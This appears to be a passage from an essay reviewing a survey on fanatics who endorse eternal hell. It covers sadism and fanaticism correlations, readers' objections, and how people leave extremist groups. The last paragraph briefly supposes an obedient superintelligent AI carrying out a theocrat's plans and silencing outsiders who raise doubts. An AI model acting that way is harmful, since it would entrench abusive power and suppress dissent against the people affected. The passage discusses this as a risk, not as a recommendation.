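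The Pakistani result depends heavily on the definition. Only 13 per cent of the original Pakistani respondents passed the filter. Of those, 51 per cent endorsed creating hell, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent also said that at least 1 per cent of people deserved it. The samples came from paid online panels, and the British and American ones used a different recruitment company from the rest. If the 1,084 people had been spread evenly, each country would have had about 180, and a result of 20 per cent would have had a margin of error of about 6 points. The differences between countries are therefore much less reliable than the finding that a noticeable minority in each gave these answers.

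Sadism plays some part. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to want hell (a correlation of 0.25), and the researchers had picked a questionnaire with no items about whether people deserve to suffer. But that correlation leaves about 94 per cent of the variation unexplained. Agreement with several statements about fanaticism correlated slightly more strongly with wanting hell (0.26 to 0.37), and the strongest link was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs whether or not other people agree. Many people who wanted hell may get no pleasure from pain but think that justice requires hell.

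The survey doesn't show whether reflection would change respondents' answers, because it recorded what they said within minutes. Althaus and his co-authors accept that many respondents may have treated the question as a chance to condemn evil people. A better test would be to describe one prisoner after his first thousand years, explain how he came to do what he did, and ask respondents again a week later. Ordinary retributivists might well relent, since most people want punishment to be in proportion to the crime, and no crime that a person can commit in one lifetime is infinitely bad. That argument would not persuade a fanatic who considers disbelief an infinite offence against God.

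The paper also gives a reason not to dismiss the quick answers. With a powerful enough AI, getting what one wants could become about as easy as filling in a questionnaire. People might then act on passing feelings that today they would soon forget. If so, a compulsory delay before any irreversible punishment would protect many victims, even if it changed no fanatic's convictions.

### Could reasonable people be fanatics without noticing?

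Readers of the essay questioned whether fanatics are as easy to recognise as it suggests. An Indonesian doctoral student pointed to the massacres of 1965–66, when anti-communists in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments that thought of themselves as rational and free. The student thought that confidence in one's own reasonableness can be as dangerous as open zealotry because it is harder to see.

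Althaus agrees that American support for the killings was horrible. He blames fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and excused any means. He also says liberal democracies were betraying their principles. Another reader objected that communists say the same about Stalin. Althaus answers that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and that a free press, elections and the release of secret documents later let people condemn them. Concentrating power in one party, by contrast, was part of the communist plan, he says.

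This is a good defence of liberal institutions, but it implies that reflection has limits. The American officials were well educated and well informed, and they belonged to a tradition that valued evidence, yet none of this stopped them at the time. The record was corrected because other people were free to expose what had happened, but this came too late for the victims. Another reader thought that people who care about the very long-term future could act similarly, since someone who expects almost infinite benefits later can excuse almost anything now. The essay acknowledges this risk.

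A different objection is that freeing fanatics from their beliefs would leave plenty of killers. One reader argued that a magic wand that removes fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan, who mainly wanted an empire. This reader would rather spread power widely enough that potential victims can fight back. The authors reply that a conqueror has no reason to make people suffer forever, and that he can bargain and reconsider. That is plausible about the worst outcomes, but it isn't a reason to avoid spreading power too. Limits on power also have the advantage that nobody has to decide first which beliefs are fanatical.

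### How people leave

Any theory of fanaticism has to explain why many fanatics give up their convictions. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, whose members picket funerals with signs saying God hates gay people. She ran its Twitter account and argued with strangers there for years. One of them, a Jewish blogger named David Abitbol, asked how the church could call for gay people's execution when Jesus had said that only someone without sin should cast the first stone. She couldn't answer him, and she left the church in 2012.

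Abitbol showed her that two of her own beliefs conflicted. She did not have to trust a source she despised to see this, so she could not dismiss the point as enemy propaganda. He had also been friendly, which made it harder to think of him as an agent of Satan. Her church was harsh but not violent, so her case may be easier than a terrorist's. Jesse Morton, who recruited for al-Qaeda from New York, was closer to violence. He later credited his change of mind partly to the Enlightenment philosophers he read in a prison library.

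Neither of them is typical. In 2017, Mary Beth Altier and colleagues published a study of 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. More of the writers said they left because they were disappointed than because their beliefs had changed. They had lost faith in the group's strategy, quarrelled with its leaders, disliked their daily tasks or burned out. Some may have given up violence but kept their convictions. The accounts come only from people who left and wanted to talk about it, so they can't show what share of members ever leave.

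Whole populations can change too, though slowly. In surveys in the American zone of occupied Germany after 1945, about half of respondents still thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out, even though they had seen their cities destroyed and the occupiers had shown them films of the concentration camps. Attitudes changed much more over the following decades, as the people who had grown up under Hitler aged and their children asked them what they had done.

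The disappointments that Altier's team found are a reason for hope about fanatics without much power, because fanatical movements tend to disappoint their followers. Prophecies fail, wars go badly and leaders turn out to be corrupt. The theocrat with an obedient superintelligent AI might avoid these disappointments. His plans would succeed, his followers would have no reason to burn out, and the AI could silence any outsider whose questions might raise doubts.
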